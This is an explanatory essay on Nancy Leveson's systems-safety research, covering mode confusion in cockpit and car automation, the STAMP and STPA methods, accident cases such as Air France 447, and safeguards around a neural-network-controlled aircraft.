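# Nancy Leveson on automation, autonomy and the hazards of human–machine interaction

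## How a supervisor's picture of an automated system becomes false

Nancy Leveson is an American computer scientist and a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she studies the safety of systems that rely on software. She wrote *Safeware* (1995), on computers in safety-critical systems, and *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), in which she gives a general theory of accidents. Part of her work concerns a recurring problem in aircraft, industrial plants and cars, in which a person supervising an automated system comes to believe something false about it and gives a command that would be right if the belief were true. Investigators tend to record this as operator error. Leveson thinks the automation's design often causes the error, and that engineers can find the cause in the design before anyone operates the system.

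Other researchers described the problem before Leveson. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the "ironies of automation". She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the rest to a person, who then has to handle the hardest moments with less practice than before. In the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots who lost track of what their cockpit computers were doing. Leveson brought the problem into software and control engineering, where an analyst can look for it in a specification.

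### Two controllers and three models

An autopilot holding a set altitude moves the aircraft's control surfaces, the aircraft responds, and sensors send back its altitude and speed. According to MIT course slides on Leveson's framework, any controller needs a goal, a way to change the state of the system, a way to observe that state, and a model of the system. Leveson calls this model the process model. It is whatever the controller, human or machine, takes to be true about the system it controls. An autopilot's process model consists of stored values and rules, and a person's is a mental model. Feedback from the controlled system keeps the process model up to date.

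In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a paper from Leveson's group at MIT, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues describe a pilot who controls the aircraft mostly by commanding the autopilot. The pilot therefore needs a model of the aircraft and a second model of the automation, covering what it is doing now and what it will do next. The autopilot has its own model of the aircraft, and any of these three models can become inaccurate while the other two stay accurate. Each additional person or computer that shares control adds more models that have to agree.

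An operator's model of the automation can be wrong from the start. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that it has to be a simplification, and that often even the designers do not fully understand what their software can do. A pilot who learns the system from a manual starts with a model that lacks whatever the manual leaves out.

A supervisor's model can also start out correct and become false because of bad feedback. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example in their handbook on hazard analysis. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left the dip out. Without that sign that they had stopped, the pilots braked harder and longer. The university could have bought stronger pedals or lectured the pilots,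 but Leveson and Thomas recommend programming the dip into the simulator.

Many of the worst divergences involve modes. A mode is a state of the automation in which it follows a particular set of rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. For example, if someone presses Caps Lock by accident and then types a correct password, the computer rejects it. This is an automation surprise, which means the system behaved differently from what its operator expected. The cause is mode confusion, in which the operator believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another, or misunderstands what a mode does. Because the password field shows only dots, the typist can't see the mistake, and may well conclude that the password is wrong and reset it.

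Cockpit automation has dozens of modes and can switch between them without an explicit command from the pilot, which engineers call an indirect mode change. Rodriguez and colleagues report that pilots then ask questions such as "What is the computer doing?" and "How do I stop it from doing that?" Leveson and her colleagues had already linked six design features, including indirect mode changes, to mode confusion.

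### Accidents without a broken part

Traditional safety analysis has trouble with these problems because it looks for components that fail. An engineer divides the system into components, estimates how often each one fails, and combines the estimates into a figure for the whole. Leveson and Thomas grant that this method works well enough for the electromechanical systems of the past. The method assumes that components behave the same alone as together, and that they fail at random with some probability. They argue that the second assumption does not hold for software and people.

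In a 2004 paper Leveson proposed a different account, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, safety is a control problem. A system is safe as long as its controllers, from software up to managers and regulators, keep its behaviour within certain constraints. They can lose control when a component fails, but Leveson's central claim is that they can also lose it when every component works as designed.

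The Mars Polar Lander is one of the handbook's examples. The spacecraft slowed its descent with engines, which its software had to shut down when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs also set off those sensors. Engineers expected these false signals, but nobody wrote them into the software requirements. The signals met the software's test for touchdown, so it shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

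Somebody left out a requirement, which Leveson and Thomas blame on the system engineering. But the sensors and the software met their specifications, so an analyst looking for parts that departed from specification would have found nothing to report. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) calls for a shift from making components more reliable to enforcing safe behaviour of the whole system.

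### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method for finding such problems in a design. An accident from the handbook illustrates the method. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until sensors indicate that the aircraft is on the ground, using signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed. When one aircraft landed on a very wet runway, its wheels hydroplaned and those signs did not appear, so the software kept the reversers locked. The aircraft overran the runway and hit a low hill beyond it.

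1. The analysts define the purpose. They list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and then the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. "The aircraft leaves the runway" is a hazard. "Brake failure" is not, because it names a cause, and naming causes this early hides the others. Turning each hazard around gives a constraint: the aircraft must stay on the runway.
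2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. Here the pilots command the reverser software, the software commands the reversers, and the wheel sensors report back.
3. They go through the commands and look for unsafe control actions, commands that lead to a hazard in some context.
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe command might have no effect. "The runway is wet, the wheels do not spin up, and the software's model has the aircraft still in flight" is one.

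The third step uses a short checklist, which Thomas (2018) credits to Leveson. A controller can fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe one, give a potentially safe one too early or too late, or stop it too soon or apply it too long. The software controlling the reversers might fail to deploy them after touchdown, deploy them in flight, deploy them seconds late, or stow them while the aircraft is still moving fast. The designers had guarded against deployment in flight, and that safeguard prevented the reversers from deploying on the ground.

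The same analysis applies to people, though later work from Leveson's group gave human controllers their own, fuller model. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that its weight-on-wheels switches did not activate. The pilots expected the thrust reversers to deploy as they always had, so they quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner, which would have been sensible if the reversers had deployed. With the reversers still stowed, the power drove the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

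Leveson and Thomas say that in all the comparisons made so far, STPA has found every scenario that older methods found, and many more. They developed and teach the method, so their claim should be discounted somewhat. A blind comparison from 2022, which MIT summarises in its list of publications, is better evidence, though Thomas co-authored that too. Separate expert teams applied STPA and an older method, HAZOP, to a real system without knowing that its flaws had already caused harm. Only the STPA team made the recommendations that would have prevented that harm.

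### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at night after a copilot pulled the nose up. The crew never recovered from the stall, and the plane fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ten years later, Leveson and two aviation specialists, Darren Straker and Shem Malmquist, presented a paper to the International Society of Air Safety Investigators with the subtitle *Systemic Problems Identified Through Analysis of Air France 447*. MIT lists it under CAST, the counterpart of STPA for accidents that have already happened. An analyst using CAST asks why an unsafe action seemed reasonable at the time. For this crash, that means examining the aircraft's modes, its feedback and the crew's training.

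Ice blocked all three pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers received wildly varying data, according to a NASA case study (2012). The flight controls then changed from Normal Law to Alternate Law 2, a mode that lacks some of the protections against stalling, according to *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (2018). No pilot had commanded the change. In Normal Law, where airline pilots do nearly all their flying, the computers prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft by pulling back on the stick, but in Alternate Law pulling back can cause a stall.

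The crew did receive notice of the change in control law. NASA describes the second pilot reading out a series of messages that included it, and suggests that the reading may have added to the confusion. The information was available in the cockpit, but as one item in a list, when the crew had the least attention to spare.

Other feedback was misleading. In *Myths and Training*, a column he wrote as president of the Flight Safety Foundation, Voss (2011) describes how the stall warning stopped once the aircraft had slowed far enough, because the computers treated readings at very low speed as invalid. When the pilot correctly stopped pulling on the stick, the aircraft gained a little speed and the warning came back on, so a pilot learning from the warning would learn that the correct action was a mistake. The warning kept stopping and restarting in this way all the way down to the ocean.

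The magazine Flying adds several less obvious gaps in the feedback a pilot gets. The sidestick has no proportionate resistance, so a pilot has little feel for how much he is commanding. The thrust levers stay still while the automation changes the power. The pitch trim adjusts itself silently, and by holding the stick back the pilot had run it to its nose-up limit, probably without noticing.

Training had not filled these gaps. Voss notes that pilots had traditionally practised stalls at low altitude, focusing on losing as little height as possible, and wonders whether the crew was flying that exercise at cruising altitude. The French investigators, the BEA, criticised both the training and the design of the stall warning, and made 41 recommendations.

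As Voss says, nobody can know what the pilots believed. According to a Flight Safety Foundation summary, the BEA left two possibilities open: the crew took the stall warnings for false alarms, or they took the shaking of the airframe for a sign of too much speed. The 2018 paper on information flow uses formal logic to infer from the pilot's dangerous input that he lacked "negative introspection" about the data he needed, meaning he was unaware that he did not know it. That fits a false process model well, but it is an inference from what he did.

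Writers outside Leveson's group have reached similar conclusions. NASA treats the crew's inputs as the proximate cause, with aircraft design and pilot training as underlying issues. Salmon, Walker and Stanton, in *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, go further and argue that the system of people and equipment as a whole lost awareness of the situation, so it makes little sense to blame individuals for the loss.

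### The objection that this excuses operators

The crew of Air France 447 recognised that they had lost reliable airspeed readings but did not carry out the checklist for it. Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice before 2009 and flown on safely. One could object that a systems approach excuses professionals who do their jobs badly. The physician Philip Levitt challenged the approach in medicine in a 2014 letter to *BMJ Quality & Safety*, citing adverse event rates that were not improving. Leveson and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker titled their reply *The Bad Apple Theory Won't Work*, after the idea that a sound system goes wrong because of a few unreliable people.

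Leveson argues mostly that blame gets in the way of preventing accidents. *The Reasons for Accidents*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives an example from her work in which coupling trains by hand killed about 16,000 railroad workers and disabled 170,000 over seven years in the late nineteenth century. Managers attributed this to worker error, but the eventual remedy was a law against coupling by hand. Slides for MIT's system safety course, on MIT OpenCourseWare, carry the slogan "Blame is the Enemy of Safety" and a warning that when investigators settle on a single root cause, they fix the symptoms and the same accident happens again.

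Her fullest example is Bhopal, where a Union Carbide plant in India released a cloud of toxic gas in 1984. A worker had washed out some pipes without a safety disk in place, and water reached a tank of methyl isocyanate. The company's lawyers blamed sabotage, but Leveson thinks this makes no difference to her argument. In *Engineering a Safer World* she describes how management had earlier turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable, to save money. It then raised the threshold of the temperature alarm from 11 °C to 20 °C to suit the warmer tank, and stopped logging the temperatures. The siren went off twenty to thirty times a week, so nobody could tell a real alert from a routine one. She calls the worker "only a minor and somewhat irrelevant player in the loss" and argues, plausibly given a similar leak the year before, that something else would have set off the accident if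 he had not.

Bhopal is an easy case for Leveson, though, because so many defences were down that one worker's care could hardly have mattered for long. In the A330 accident, a different response from the pilots would probably have saved the aircraft, and the success of other crews suggests that individual skill mattered a good deal. Leveson can accept this, because skill comes from selection and training, which are part of the control structure. Her argument is also about preventing the next accident, and it leaves open whether a particular person deserves discipline for the last one. But she rejects an investigation that ends with the pilot's mistake, because the next crew will face the same stall warning.

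## Finding the causes of mode confusion in aircraft software

An engineer who wants to spare the next crew such a trap has to recognise it in the design documents. In 1997 Leveson, then at the University of Washington, and four colleagues listed what to look for. They drew on Sarter and Woods's studies of airline pilots and described six features of software that tend to produce mode confusion:

- Ambiguous interfaces. The computer interprets the same input differently depending on its mode, or shows the same output for different conditions. In some word processors, a typist who believes the program is in insert mode can type a word and have the program carry out the letters as commands.
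- Inconsistent behaviour. Similar goals call for different actions. Two warnings may look like a pair, although one requires the pilot to act and the other does not.
- Indirect mode changes. An autopilot nearing its assigned altitude, for instance, switches by itself from climbing to levelling off.
- Lack of feedback. Two modes may produce the same display, so the operator can't tell them apart, or a change may arrive without warning.
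- Limits on operator authority. The software blocks or ignores a command, usually to prevent something dangerous, as with the thrust reversers that stayed locked on a wet runway. Pilots can also get into trouble by counting on a limit that no longer applies, such as the stall protection that Air France 447 lost.
- Unintended side effects. An action does something besides what the operator wanted. A pilot enters a new target value, and the entry also changes the mode.

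Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) point out in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* that designers often have good reasons for these features. Automating any task introduces indirect mode changes, and a side effect can be convenient, as when selecting a function also switches the system on. An analyst can use the list to decide which parts of the design to examine more closely, but most of the features found this way will stay.

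### "Oops, it didn't arm"

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. NASA researcher Everett Palmer described five cases in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. Leveson and Palmer later analysed one of these cases, and Rushby (2002) goes through it in detail in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

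The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In one mode it climbs at a rate the pilot sets, and in another it climbs at whatever rate keeps a chosen airspeed. A separate function, the altitude capture, stops the climb at the altitude the pilot has dialled in. If the capture is not armed, the aircraft keeps climbing. Close to the chosen altitude, the autopilot enters a third pitch mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and it disarms the capture because this third mode now stops the climb.

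Air traffic control had told the crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain dialled in 5,000, which armed the autopilot to capture that altitude, and set a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the button for climbing at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot went into its levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the wheel that sets the rate of climb to about 4,000 feet a minute. This switched the autopilot from levelling off back to a plain climb, with no capture armed to stop it. As the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with an alarm sounding.

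Even the captain's explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it. The only sign was a small window on the mode display that went from "ALT" to blank, and nobody can read a display and change their mind in a tenth of a second. New Electronics' *Implications for interface design when software and hardware disagree* quotes Palmer's observation that the crews seemed to know the state of the aircraft but not the state of the automation. He wanted the display to show the path the aircraft was about to fly instead of cryptic mode labels.

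Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, proposed modelling the software's behaviour and searching the model for features that lead operators into mistakes. For the altitude case, they wrote a formal specification of the relevant part of the autopilot and searched it by hand for indirect mode changes. They found the switch into the levelling-off mode and its awkward interaction with the capture. To fix this, they suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft had reached its altitude and was holding it, but warned that this might conflict with other design goals.

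The autopilot's specification looks sound on its own, though. Its rules are clear, and the autopilot followed them. The flaw becomes visible only when the analyst compares the specification with the pilot's expectation that an armed capture will eventually stop the climb. Rodriguez and colleagues draw the lesson that the analyst also needs a simple model of what the user thinks the software does.

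### Three models of a descent

In 2000, Rodriguez and colleagues, including Leveson, tried this on a much larger system, the part of a flight management computer that controls an airliner's vertical path. They based the example on the pilot's guide for the MD-11 but made up much of the information because they did not know the real design. Their findings illustrate the method but are not evidence about the MD-11.

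The team built three models. The user model describes how the pilot expects the automation to behave. The team based it on the pilot's guide, which they treated as a stand-in for what a trained pilot believes, and did not try to model the pilot's mind. The task model lists what the pilot does during a descent, down to key presses and the display cues that prompt them. The third model is a detailed specification of what the automation actually does.

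They then compared the pilot's tasks with the expected behaviour to look for the six features. They also compared the expected behaviour with the specification to look for places where a pilot who trusted the manual would be wrong.

The clearest result concerns an aircraft that descends too fast. When its speed is more than five knots above the target, the message "ADD DRAG" appears and the pilot must apply the speed brakes. A stricter rule applies near the altitude where a speed limit begins. In US airspace, for example, aircraft below 10,000 feet must generally fly no faster than 250 knots. If the aircraft is still flying faster than the limit when it is 750 feet above that altitude (10,750 feet in the US example), the computer displays a message that the speed limit has been exceeded, makes the limit altitude its new target, switches to a mode called Descent Path Overspeed and levels the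 aircraft. Once the speed has fallen to three knots below the limit (247 knots), the computer clears the message and resumes the descent.

The pilot has commanded neither the level-off nor the new descent. The flight mode annunciator, the display meant to show the current mode, stays the same throughout. A message about speed appears on another screen and later disappears, and the pilot has to work out from that why the aircraft has stopped descending.

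In an MIT thesis on the same project, Rodriguez traces this to the way engineers had written the specification. The entry for the overspeed mode did not mention any display announcing it, and the rules for the "ADD DRAG" message were in a different section, with no link between the two. Rodriguez proposes a short program to go through the specification's tables and list every mode change that no display reports. For the overspeed descent, Rodriguez and colleagues suggest alerts that read "stop descent" and "begin descent". The mode would still change by itself, but the pilot would be more likely to notice.

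They also found inconsistent behaviour. "ADD DRAG" has a counterpart, "REDUCE DRAG", which appears when the aircraft is more than five knots too slow. The pilot doesn't have to respond to it, because the computer adds thrust by itself at ten knots below the target. A pilot who has learned that the computer corrects the speed after "REDUCE DRAG" could wait for it to do the same after "ADD DRAG".

The pilot's guide contradicted the specification. According to the guide, the automatic vertical profile disengages as soon as the pilot selects a lower altitude and a rate of descent, but in the specification, the early-descent procedure required the profile to be active. A pilot who reads the guide carefully therefore forms a false mental model of the automation.

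A team of students who were new to both the specification language and the aircraft needed about eight person-months to build the specification. Rodriguez found it very hard, and possibly impossible, to keep an accurate picture of the whole system in mind, which matters because pilots have to supervise this software in flight.

### Automating the search

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used a model checker for the search. A model checker is a program that takes a system written as a finite set of states and rules, and applies the rules in every possible order. It stops when it reaches a state that breaks a condition the analyst has set, or when there are no new states to check.

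For the altitude case Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its pitch mode and whether the capture was armed. A third variable stood for the pilot's belief that the aircraft would stop at the chosen altitude. The condition was that the pilot expects a level-off exactly when one is coming:

pilot expects level-off = (capture armed OR autopilot in levelling-off mode)

The program took 0.24 seconds, on a 1990s desktop computer, to print the sequence that had caught the captain.

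| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects level-off | Condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Set rate of climb | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms the capture | Set rate of climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot sets a new rate of climb | Set rate of climb | No | Yes | No |

Rushby next entered Leveson and Palmer's repair, and the program found a new problem. A pilot who pressed altitude hold partway up would now disarm the capture without expecting to. After he fixed that, the program found another mismatch. Pressing the capture button a second time should cancel the capture, but it had no effect once a level-off had begun. After one more change, the program checked all seven reachable states and found no errors. Leveson and Palmer had missed the altitude-hold problem when working by hand, on a system with only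 a few states.

He could also model a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that flipped the pilot's belief at random. This produced errors everywhere, but they disappeared once the design included a light showing whether the capture was armed and the modeled pilot checked it before every action. Designers can use this method to compare displays before building them.

Joshi and colleagues used similar tools on the mode logic of a flight guidance system, which generates the steering commands an autopilot follows. Its roll mode is a default that the pilot never selects directly. The team began with a list of 19 ways the system could enter this mode, and found two more when they tried to prove the list complete. Neither was surprising in hindsight, but people who knew the specification well had overlooked both.

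The search works outside aviation too. In 2020 Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, examined the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which holds either a set speed or a set distance from the car in front. Working from Leveson's categories, they wrote four properties that a predictable system would have and listed every case in which the standard broke one. They left out the categories of unintended side effects, which concern parts of the system's state other than its mode, and lack of feedback, which concerns the design of the display.

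| Property | What it requires | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same situation always leads to the same next mode | 46 | 24 |
| Consistent behaviour | No variable hidden from the driver affects the next mode | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | In a given mode, the driver's command always has the same effect | 8 | 8 |
| Direct mode changes only | The mode never changes without the driver | 24 | 18 |
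| Total | | 116 | 62 |

Byrnes and Sturton traced the violations to seven ambiguities in the standard. One concerns simultaneous events. If the driver presses cancel just as the car ahead slows down, the standard leaves open whether the system switches off or begins following that car. They suggest giving the driver's commands priority over everything except system errors.

To decide which violations were dangerous, they modelled the driver's car with one car in front and one behind, in eight traffic situations. In the model, a confused driver acts on the wrong belief for 1.5 seconds and then corrects the mistake. They counted a violation as dangerous if the mistake led to a crash from starting conditions in which a driver who knew the mode would have been safe.

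The figure of 62 needs some qualification. The cars start 4.5 metres apart and can travel at up to 40 metres a second, fast enough to cover that gap in about a ninth of a second, so the traffic conditions are severe. A manufacturer also has to settle many of the ambiguities when it builds a car, so a particular model could have fewer of these problems. And people buy the system for some of the indirect changes, such as the switch from holding a speed to following a slower car.

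### Possible confusion and actual confusion

None of these methods shows how often mode confusion occurs. A model checker treats a sequence of events that happens every day the same as one that might happen once in a million flights.

Evidence that pilots do get confused has to come from other sources, such as surveys and incident reports. Joshi and colleagues cite an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, published in 1999, in which 73% said they had inadvertently selected a wrong mode and 61% agreed that some things about the automation still surprised them. They also cite MIT researchers who found 184 incidents linked to mode awareness in NASA's collection of safety reports. These figures are good evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but they don't give a rate per flight or connect the confusion to particular design features. Palmer thought that crews caught and corrected almost all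 their errors quickly, as the crew in the altitude case did.

Mode confusion is difficult to measure directly. *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, an article on automated driving, says researchers often infer it from behaviour. They treat a driver who acts suitably for the current mode as aware of it, and one who doesn't as confused. But a driver can brake at the right moment while wrong about the mode, or know the mode and react late.

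Somebody therefore has to judge each finding. Joshi and colleagues found, for example, that when a pilot presses the switch for the flight director, which shows steering cues, the mode displays may stay on or go off depending partly on whether the copilot's flight director is on. The pilot can check that only by looking across at the copilot's screen. This meets their definition of a hidden mode, but they doubt it matters much. They would take such findings to pilots and human-factors specialists, and Rodriguez and colleagues say much the same about theirs.

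Engineers should watch pilots in a simulator, and nobody in this literature suggests otherwise, but this kind of testing has limits. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that simulator studies are expensive, that dangerous errors are rare and depend on the situation, and that people change how they use automation over time. Rushby adds that a few test flights cover only a small fraction of what pilot and automation can do together. His own method, however, leaves out the limits of attention and the difficulty of recalling the right mental model under pressure.

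The bigger gap is that Rodriguez, Rushby, Joshi, Byrnes and their co-authors all did the analysis but didn't test whether people make fewer mistakes with the repaired design. The case for the approach rests on its ability to find plausible problems with little effort, which it does well.

### STPA on the Boeing 777 autopilot

A search for suspicious features produces a long, unranked list. STPA begins from the losses an engineer wants to prevent, so it shows why each problem it identifies matters. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, including Leveson, tailored the method to mode confusion and applied it to the Boeing 777 autopilot in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (2023). Their approach makes the process model of each controller explicit, both pilot and autopilot. The analyst can then look for feedback that would leave the pilot with a false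 belief and write a requirement that removes the cause.

In the STPA version of the altitude case, the hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other traffic. The unsafe control action is that the pilot sets a new rate of climb after the autopilot has begun to level off. In the loss scenario, the pilot believes the capture is still armed because the only sign of the change was a window going blank. The resulting requirement is that a new rate of climb must not cancel a level-off unless the pilot clearly intends it. Leveson and Palmer had already found the same flaw by looking for indirect mode changes, but the STPA version also records what could happen if the designers don't fix it.

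Another advantage is that the analyst can assign different beliefs to different pilots. Basnight (2025), in *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft*, a thesis that Leveson supervised, studied tiltrotors, which take off like helicopters and cruise like aeroplanes. Most pilots have trained on one or the other, so they bring different mental models to the same cockpit. A single user model taken from the manual would not include these differences. Basnight examined two accidents involving the MV-22B Osprey, a military tiltrotor, and then looked for unsafe commands from both the pilot and the flight control computer in a new design.

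In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, another thesis under Leveson, Harrington (2025) warns that analysts who use STPA without much training in human factors may miss critical interactions between people and machines. Harrington cites research that engineers can't reliably spot such problems, though they often assume they can because they are human themselves. For teams without a specialist, Harrington offers templates for writing scenarios about human behaviour, and tries them out on the US system that handles data from over-the-counter medical tests.

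## What the method found in automated driving and other autonomous systems

Before Harrington wrote those templates, John Thomas and Megan France had worked on the same weakness. In *Engineering for humans*, a 2017 thesis that Leveson supervised, France objects that STPA gives analysts little guidance on why people behave as they do. Its diagrams show a driver and a parking computer the same way, as a box with a process model inside. Thomas developed a fuller model of the human controller, and France tested it on automated parking in a project with General Motors.

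### Why a driver might not brake

The model covers what the person believes, how new information changes those beliefs, and how the person then chooses an action. In *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016) work through the case of a driver who has let the car park itself. The computer does not react to an obstacle in the way, and the driver does not brake.

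The analysts begin with what the driver might wrongly believe. The driver may be wrong about the state of the system, thinking it is on when it has switched itself off, or about its behaviour, thinking the computer is dealing with the obstacle and will brake. The driver may also be wrong about the environment, either because they haven't seen the obstacle or because they don't realise the car is heading for it. Green and colleagues also separate drivers who wrongly believe the way is clear from drivers who know they aren't sure, and who may therefore look round and check.

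Next, the analysts ask how each false belief arose. If the system switched itself off, the driver may have missed the change, or noticed it without understanding it. A designer needs to know which happened, because a louder chime would help only a driver who missed the change.

Finally, they suppose that the driver knows the system is on, sees the obstacle and knows the computer hasn't reacted, but still doesn't brake. The driver may not know that the brake pedal works during automatic parking, may be trying to switch the system off instead, or may be giving the computer another second to react. A clearer display of the current mode would not help in any of these cases.

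The categories overlap a little, since not knowing that the pedal works is also a false belief about the system. This does little harm, because analysts use the categories as prompts to keep looking after they have found one explanation. A bigger limitation is that the analysis, like the cockpit studies, doesn't show which explanations are common. *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) applied the same model to a past accident, the Air France 447 stall.

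### Four parking systems

The General Motors project compared four designs for a parking system, each more automated than the one before. The levels come from a scale by the standards body SAE International, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself under all conditions). The letters distinguish two designs at the same level.

| Design | What the computer does | Unsafe driver actions | Of these, shared with the previous design | Unsafe computer actions | Total |
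|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Steers | 42 | – | 5 | 47 |
| Level 2a | Also brakes | 41 | 35 | 13 | 54 |
| Level 2b | Also shifts gear and accelerates | 38 | 30 | 28 | 66 |
| Level 3 | Also detects and responds to obstacles | 44 | 32 | 28 | 72 |

The driver does less of the parking in each successive design, yet the number of unsafe driver actions hardly changes and is highest at Level 3. The kinds of mistake do change. Between Level 2b and Level 3, six unsafe driver actions disappear and twelve new ones appear, so more than a quarter of those listed at Level 3 are mistakes that the designers of Level 2b didn't have to consider. MIT likewise reports in its summary of the project that automation reduced the impact of some driver errors but introduced new types.

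The list of unsafe computer actions never gets shorter from one design to the next, because every action on it remains possible. The total rises by about half from Level 1 to Level 3.

This doesn't mean that a Level 3 system is 50% more dangerous. "The driver does not brake for an obstacle" counts as one unsafe action regardless of how often it happens or how much harm it causes. The count also depends on how finely the analysts divide the actions. When the computer takes over detecting obstacles, its count stays at 28, presumably because it has no new commands to issue. But the car now relies on the computer to detect pedestrians, which greatly changes what can go wrong.

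The slides also include no count for a car without parking assistance, so we can't tell from them whether any of the four designs is safer than parking by hand. The totals are more useful for comparing how much work each design requires. A company that chooses Level 3 over Level 1 has 72 unsafe actions to prevent instead of 47, and it can learn this before building a prototype.

### Cars with no driver

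Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis. They are Level 4 vehicles, meaning that under certain conditions they do all the driving without human supervision. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It says they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that average human drivers would have had in the same areas.

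These are the company's own figures, and they depend on some adjustments, such as raising the human crash rate to allow for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. But a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached almost the same result with a different approach. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Together, these results are strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on city streets.

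More automation gave General Motors a longer list of hazards, while Waymo had fewer crashes. The difference may come partly from the role of the human supervisor. The General Motors parking study stopped at Level 3, where a person still has to be ready to take over. IIHS notes that supervising partial automation is monotonous, which wears down attention, and that many drivers trust the system too much. Waymo's cars have no supervisor to make these mistakes. Neither study compares supervised cars with driverless ones, so they can't show how much of Waymo's advantage comes from having no supervisor.

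Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, because its figures for human drivers cover only surface streets. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's freeway driving, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. A widely shared video had also shown one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that within a week Waymo had paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them.

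Those incidents involved people who would be missing from a diagram of car and driver. In STAMP's terms, a road crew that closes a lane and an officer who holds back traffic are both controllers. They give commands to every vehicle on the road and expect drivers to understand them. If a car's software doesn't recognise the command, the officer has a false model of what the car will do and can't brake the car. An STPA of a driverless car therefore has to include the people outside it.

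Before a self-driving car goes driverless, companies test prototypes with a safety driver on board to supervise. *STPA: A Systems Approach Applicable to Self-Driving Cars*, an MIT case study of a real project, covers the safety drivers' training as well as the software and the project's management.

*A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, from the University of Warwick, uses Thomas and France's categories of belief to design tests for safety drivers. In its main example, a safety driver brakes too late for a roundabout, believing that the automation is on and will slow the car, and that the roundabout is still far away. One possible cause is a delay in the display that shows whether the automation is on. The testers therefore delay the display as the car approaches a roundabout and see whether this misleads the driver. Tests like this could provide the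 human trials that the cockpit studies lacked.

Regulators also remain, and like any other controller they need feedback. IIHS found that US companies must report crashes involving self-driving vehicles but not how many miles the vehicles drive. Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

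### Aircraft, trains and teams

In July 2023 the US Air Force flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of a neural network. Engineers had trained the network in simulation using deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Ryan Bowers, of the squadron that ran the test, and John Thomas had applied STPA before the flight.

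Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, introduce the method with a simpler example. An autonomous aircraft is coming in to land, low on fuel. Its software estimates the crosswind from how much the aircraft is slipping sideways at altitude, decides that the wind is too strong and abandons the landing without warning. The remote operator expected it to land because he or she had a report that the wind on the ground was fine. Each controller acts sensibly on its own information, but the software doesn't have the ground report and the operator doesn't have the software's estimate. The operator asks the aircraft to land again, it aborts again, and the operator is slow to override it while the fuel runs down.

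For the real aircraft, the analysts assumed that the neural network "could do anything at any time" instead of trying to predict its behavior, and asked whether the safeguards around it would be enough. The aircraft's computer limited each of the network's commands to a permitted range and switched the network off if the aircraft went outside its speed or altitude limits. A remote pilot could also switch it off at any time.

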